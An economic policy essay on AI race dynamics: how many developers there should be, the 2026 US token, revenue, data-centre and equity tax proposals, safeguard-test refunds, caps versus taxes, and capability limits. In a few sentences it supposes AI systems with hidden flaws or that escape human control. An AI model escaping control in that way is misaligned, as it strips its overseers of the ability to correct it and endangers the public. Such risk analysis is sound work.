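Fewer AI systems are safer if one bad system is enough for a catastrophe. If each system independently has a 2% chance of a dangerous hidden flaw, the chance that at least one is flawed is 2% with one system and 9.6% with five. But if the danger is that hospitals, banks and power grids all fail together because they rely on the same model, a single system carries a 2% risk, while the chance that all five independent systems are flawed is about one in 300 million. The real benefit of having several developers is smaller, because they train their models in similar ways and so probably share some flaws.

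Having fewer developers means fewer outside checks on each one. Rivals can test a developer's products, hire staff who leave over safety and tell a regulator which precautions are feasible. A small group of firms may also find it easier to break a rule together. Three German carmakers agreed to limit the size of the tanks for diesel exhaust-cleaning fluid because buyers wanted the boot space, and their cars polluted more as a result. Barahona and colleagues cite research on vehicle makers suggesting that enforcement weakens when firms cheat in the same way, because responsibility is spread out or detection is less likely.

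In the race models, a safe AGI is a success whoever owns it, but *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats ownership as important too. In its scenario, governments under pressure from geopolitical rivals give AI companies special legal treatment. The companies use it to absorb large parts of the economy, such as energy and logistics, and then become part of the security state. They could eventually cut off a country's access to essential systems, much as a national strike would. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk that depends on how expensive it is to catch up with the best models, but still treats competition policy as a critical safeguard. A tax that excluded newcomers would undermine that safeguard. Two people can therefore agree on every number in the toy race and still want opposite policies, if one mainly fears loss of control and the other fears a private monopoly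 on intelligence.

In the Cournot market, going from five sellers to two raises the price from $33 to $47 and cuts buyers' gains by 36%.

The market may also become concentrated without a safety policy that encourages it. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models a feedback loop in which a company's users generate data that improve its product and attract more users. If the loop is strong enough compared with the speed at which data go out of date, the market tips towards a single firm. The paper argues that training on human feedback and synthetic data has pushed AI past that point. It suggests a tax on data, or compulsory sharing, to restore competition, so a tax can also be used against concentration. The claim that AI has passed the tipping point is theoretical, and the five developers that were still close together at the end of 2025 are some evidence against it.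 *AI and the Economy* (2026), a review of the field, describes both lower barriers for start-ups that use AI and economies of scale that favour dominant firms.

The earlier finding from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* that competing firms invest more in safety applies to companies that build products on a language model. The language model's provider may invest too little, because it doesn't collect all the benefit. Frontier developers are mostly in the provider's position. But the paper's economic model has only one provider, so it doesn't show whether a second would help.

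### Racing under an approval rule

Drug development suggests that an industry can race hard without many dangerous releases. *Tufts CSDD says drug companies are in competitive development races* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2015) describes a Tufts University study of drugs that reached the market after another drug of the same type. Of those in 2005–2011, 90% had started clinical trials, or applied for permission to start them, before the first drug won approval. The companies were racing one another, but none could sell a drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had accepted the evidence.

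The regulator can even speed up the race. Since 2012, senior FDA staff have given promising drugs for serious conditions extra attention during development. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) summarizes a study that found this brought drugs to market sooner while maintaining safety standards. Some earlier studies linked shorter reviews to more side effects, so the extra staff time probably matters more than the shorter deadline.

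AI lacks some of what makes approval rules work elsewhere, because nobody can safely run a trial of a system that might escape control. A developer might also cause a disaster with a model that it uses only internally and never submits for approval. The comparison is still reasonable for ordinary harms and some kinds of misuse. An approval rule also does not require the government to decide how many developers there should be.

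Such a rule would rely on honest testers, and the Chilean stations show why that is a risk. If AI developers choose and pay their own evaluators, the evaluators have the same reason to be lenient as a station that wants drivers to come back. Barahona and colleagues recommend a single station for each market. Where that isn't politically possible, they would assign each driver to a station and charge a "switching tax" to anyone who changes stations, though they find that this never works quite as well. A government could likewise assign each AI developer an evaluator and charge developers that switch.

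## How current tax proposals would act on a race

Unlike a charge on developers that switch evaluators, most of the AI taxes that American lawmakers proposed in 2026 are not meant to improve safety. Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to correct harmful activity, to redistribute AI's costs and gains, and to pay for government oversight. Most of the 2026 proposals are based on the second. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that the debate moved to "which tax?" before lawmakers had decided what they wanted.

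### What lawmakers proposed

| Proposal | Who pays, and on what | Rate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax (Casar) | Large AI companies, on the value of tokens or on AI revenue | 2% of token value or 3% of revenue, whichever is more, rising with unemployment | Went to House committees in August |
| AI Horizon Fund (Kelly) | The largest technology companies, on AI use, "excess profits" and digital advertising | – | Introduced in the Senate in September |
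| AI revenue tax (Schatz) | AI companies, on revenue | – | Planned in February |
| Data centre receipts tax (Wyden) | Data centre operators, on gross receipts | "Low single-digit" | White paper in August |
| Data centre electricity tax (Salinas) | Data centres above 1 megawatt, on electricity | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Introduced in the House in August |
| Data centre electricity tax (Virginia) | Data centres, on electricity | 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, up to $600 million a year in total | Enacted in June for two years |
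| Sovereign wealth fund (Sanders) | AI companies with over $200 million of AI receipts, in new shares | Half of the company | Went to a Senate committee in June |

The sponsors mainly want to raise money for people AI might harm. Representative Greg Casar would spend token tax revenue on jobs in fields such as house building and child care. Senator Mark Kelly would fund worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). Representative Andrea Salinas would spend an estimated $1.76 billion a year on areas such as public lands and affordable housing, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

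The aims of AI taxes listed in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) include discouraging speculative investment and checking concentrations of power, which relate more closely to the race. But Senator Ron Wyden's staff promise that their taxes "will not end data center development".

### Taxes on tokens, revenue and profits

Casar and two other Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on 6 August. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reported the starting rates, which would apply while unemployment is 5% or less. A revenue tax works much like a prize tax, so in the contest between four developers, a 3% rate would cut each one's effort by at most 3%, and by less if customers paid part of the tax.

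Training a model sells no tokens, so the bill doesn't tax it directly. Whether the bill taxes models that a developer uses only internally depends on whether it counts tokens sold or tokens processed. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, describes a tax on the tokens that companies sell. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary for the public, describes a tax on the tokens they process. If only sales count, a developer could use its best model for its own research and owe nothing. If processing counts, it would owe 2% of the tokens' market value, and monitoring its models for safety would also cost slightly more.

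The rising rate might matter more for the race than the 2%. An interview on TaxProf Blog, a site about tax law, explains that the tax would apply to tokens instead of corporate profits because token use would grow as AI put people out of work, while profits might have nothing to do with AI. A developer hoping to build AGI that replaces most workers should therefore expect to pay the highest rate if it succeeds. But a recession unrelated to AI would also raise the rate.

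For open-weight models, the company that runs the model pays the tax, and only if it uses the model to cut workforce costs. A tax advantage of 2 or 3% is unlikely to make much difference when open-weight models are already so much cheaper.

Irwin and colleagues would tax tokens only at final use, in the customer's country. A Chinese developer selling to Americans would then pay the same rate as an American one, which removes one way for a tax to shift the lead. Irwin and colleagues rate this tax as a low risk to innovation and a tax on computing operations as a high one. For a government that wants to slow a race, the higher risk is an argument for taxing computing operations.

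Kelly's "excess profits" tax would fall on the profits from winning the race. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. They would probably owe nothing under Kelly's tax at first either, but they would expect to owe it if they won. How much that expectation slowed them would depend on whether the winner could deduct what it had spent on the race.

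Senator Brian Schatz's office described its plan as a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI companies' revenue, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). If the rate rises with revenue, the winner pays a larger share of its revenue than the runners-up, which narrows the gap between winning and losing. That gap drives spending on the race, so a tax meant to fund worker retraining could slow the race more than a flat tax that raised the same amount.

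### Taxes on data centres

An electricity tax is a light tax on effort. A leading AI chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws perhaps 1.4 kilowatts. It uses about 12,000 kilowatt-hours in a year of constant running, so the tax under Salinas's bill would be about $120. If the chip costs $30,000 and lasts five years, the tax would add 2% to its annual cost. It would apply equally to training, safety testing, customer service and computing unrelated to AI.

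Virginia's tax covers electricity that data centres generate themselves as well as what they buy, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026). Collections reach the $600 million limit at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and the industry pays no more tax on electricity it uses beyond that. Virginia also kept its sales tax exemption for data centre equipment, which costs the state roughly three times as much as the new tax can raise, so on balance it still subsidizes compute.

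Senator Elizabeth Warren also wants a federal tax on data centres' energy use, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026).

Wyden's proposal reaches unreleased models most fully. Training a model in the developer's own data centre generates no sales, so an ordinary receipts tax would miss it. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would therefore assign the largest operators a minimum level of receipts, based on the cost of each data centre plus a profit margin. The rule might cover any company with more than $25 billion of data centre assets. It would also cover data centres that mainly serve one customer, if that customer spends at least $2 billion a year on such services.

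At a 3% rate and a 20% margin over cost, a data centre that costs $10 billion a year to run would owe $360 million, whatever it computes. That is a 3.6% tax on effort, which would cut effort in the contest by about 3.5%. Like any flat compute tax, it also applies to safety work.

Wyden would also stop companies from deducting the whole cost of new data centre equipment in the first year, as would a July bill from Senator Mark Warner. For a company that pays 21% tax, spreading the deduction for a chip over five years costs about 3% of the chip's price at an interest rate of 8%. Google and Meta would pay this cost directly, while OpenAI and Anthropic would pay it only through the rent on their compute.

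The usual objection is that companies will build elsewhere. Leddy reports the Tax Foundation's warning that Wyden's and Warner's proposals could drive data centre investment overseas. Senator Mike Rounds told Roll Call that he would rather have decisions about AI made in the United States than in China. Wyden's staff left open how his proposal would treat foreign data centres. A tax of 3 or 4% probably wouldn't move many data centres abroad, but a rate high enough to slow the race might.

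### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would make large AI companies issue new shares to the government until it owned half of each. It would apply to companies that develop, distribute or sell models that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, and to data centre, chip and robotics businesses. A company that earns over $200 million from AI would be covered if it developed such a model, even if it never released it. The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026), and Roll Call reported in September that it had no co-sponsors.

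The bill would work like a 50% prize tax on spending funded by selling new shares, which would halve effort in the contest. The company would have to give the government a new share for every share it issued later. If a developer sold shares to raise $10 billion for compute, private investors would put up the whole $10 billion, but private owners would get only half of what it earned. Without this requirement, the government's half stake would look neutral, like a profits tax with full relief for losses, because the government would bear half the costs and take half the gains.

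The bill would not have that effect on spending funded by revenue or loans. It would therefore slow developers that rely on issuing new shares, and give them a reason to borrow instead.

Common ownership could also make the race less intense, since an owner of several rivals gains little when one beats another. The bill mostly rules this out. The commission that votes the government's shares could press each company on public safety, but it could not coordinate the conduct of competing companies, for example by voting for all of them to slow down together.

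The table sets out how each type of tax would work.

| Tax | Falls on | Unreleased models | Safety compute | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Output, and so the prize | Untaxed if only sales count | Untaxed if only sales count | Most users of open-weight models |
| AI revenue or excess profits | Prize | Untaxed until they earn money | Untaxed | Companies without revenue or profits |
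| Data centre electricity | Effort and output | Taxed | Taxed | Data centres elsewhere |
| Data centre receipts | Effort and output | Taxed | Taxed | Perhaps data centres abroad |
| Half of all shares | Prize, when new shares pay for the effort | Covered | Taxed like other spending | Companies below $200 million of AI receipts |

None of them is a charge on harm from an AI system.

### Refunds for demonstrated safeguards

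A tax can depend on how the payer behaves. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, suggested to Wyden's staff that the government adjust an energy tax for data centre operators that cut households' electricity rates by at least 1%. A tax could reward safeguards in the same way.

Suppose the government taxes compute at 25% and refunds the tax in full to any developer that passes a demanding test of its safeguards. In the contest with four developers and a $1,000 billion prize, if two pass and two fail, each developer that passes has a 33% chance of winning and each that fails has a 17% chance. Total effort falls from $750 billion without the tax to $667 billion. The refund makes developers with better safeguards more likely to win, which a tax without the refund can't do.

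It also gives them a strong reason to pass. If the other three pass, the fourth expects to earn $62.5 billion if it passes too and about $14 billion if it fails, so it would pay up to $49 billion for the safeguards.

Once all four developers pass, nobody pays the tax and their effort returns to its untaxed level. Rebates in proportion to output similarly keep cement makers producing. A fixed refund for each developer that passes, however much compute it buys, would keep effort at its taxed level, but the reward for passing would be smaller.

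Both versions rely on the test, and developers would train their models to do well on it. If a developer chose and paid the evaluator, the evaluator might be as lenient as a Chilean inspection station.

### A prize tax with an entry fee

An entry fee can limit the number of developers, but those that remain have more to win. If a fee keeps out the fourth developer, each of the other three raises its effort from $187.5 billion to $222 billion. A prize tax of about 16% brings each developer's effort back to about $187.5 billion, so total effort falls from $750 billion with four developers to about $560 billion with three.

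With the prize tax in place, each of four developers would expect to earn about $53 billion, and each of three about $93 billion. Any fee between those amounts would limit the race to exactly three developers. The government would collect the fee before the race ends, so it would keep the money even if the winner later got the prize tax repealed. But the fee would exclude a careful newcomer as readily as a reckless one.

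### A tax on the lead

A government could instead tax a developer on how far its best model is ahead of the field, so a follower would owe no tax for catching up. Suppose each month of lead earns a developer $4 billion, and the first month costs $1 billion to gain, the second $2 billion, and so on. Without the tax, the developer keeps going until it is four months ahead. With a tax of $2 billion for each month of lead, it stops at two.

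This discourages only the spending that serves to get further ahead. It has three problems, though:

- A leader with a long lead can afford to pause for safety work, and this tax shortens the lead.
- If the government measures only released models, a developer can avoid the tax by keeping its best model to itself. It could also help its rivals catch up, for instance by publishing the weights of an older model.
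- The measurements disagree. Some estimates of how far open-weight models trail are twice as long as others, so the choice of test could double the bill.

### A price or a limit

A tax fixes the price of an activity but leaves the amount uncertain, while a cap fixes the amount and leaves the price uncertain. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the American economist Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when the government doesn't know how firms will respond.

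Suppose the government wants to control compute and thinks one more unit is worth $30 billion minus $1 billion for each unit developers already have. The marginal external damage is $20 billion at 10 units and rises by $3 billion with each further unit. The best amount is then 10 units, where the two are equal, and the government can get it with a cap of 10 units or a tax of $20 billion a unit.

If every unit is worth $4 billion more to developers than the government thought, the best amount is 11 units. Under the cap, developers buy 10, and society loses $2 billion compared with the best outcome. Under the tax, they buy 14, and society loses $18 billion. If each extra unit did only $0.5 billion more damage than the one before, society would lose about $1.3 billion under the tax and about $5.3 billion under the cap.

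Weitzman's rule for the average advantage of a tax over a cap is

σ²(b − s)/(2b²)

where σ² is the variance of the government's error, b is how fast the value of another unit falls, and s is how fast the marginal damage rises. The tax is better when b is larger than s, and the cap is better when s is larger. A larger error makes the choice matter more.

The error could be large for AI. A compute tax might cut purchases by a fifth, or not at all in its first year if chip makers lower their prices to offset it. It is harder to say how steeply the damage rises. If there is a known level of capability beyond which people could lose control of a system, the damage rises very steeply near that level, and a cap is much safer than a tax. If nobody knows where that level is, the expected damage rises more gradually across the range where it might be, and the case for a cap is weaker.

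Racing strengthens the case for a cap. Weitzman's formula counts the value developers lose under a cap as a loss to society, but in a race, much of what a developer gains from extra compute comes at its rivals' expense. If a cap cut the four developers' effort equally, each would still have a one in four chance of winning and would save money.

A cap or tax on compute limits capability less each year, because better methods get more capability out of the same chips. This is a reason to limit capability directly.

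### Agreed limits on capability

The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November would do that by setting how far AI may exceed human ability. According to Constantin's report, they suggested measuring this by perplexity, an idea that came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

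Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results and can make it more capable without improving its text prediction.

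Plott made this point about taxing the product instead of the smoke. A tax on perplexity would fail in the same way. A government that can't measure capability well can't cap it well either. Compute is a cruder measure, but it is easier to count.

Limits that companies agree on among themselves also carry legal risk. The Associated Press (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, reported that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal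 exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The suit's claims are only allegations, but they give cautious lawyers a reason to keep rivals from discussing pace at all. A tax avoids this problem because each company can pay it without making any agreement with the others. A government-imposed cap would also avoid it.

Faivre and Cen point out that major tax bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, whereas most other bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. But Senate rules let opponents strike a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its purpose. A compute tax that refunded nearly all its revenue to developers with good safeguards could be vulnerable to that challenge, while Casar's token tax, which exists to raise money, would be much less vulnerable.
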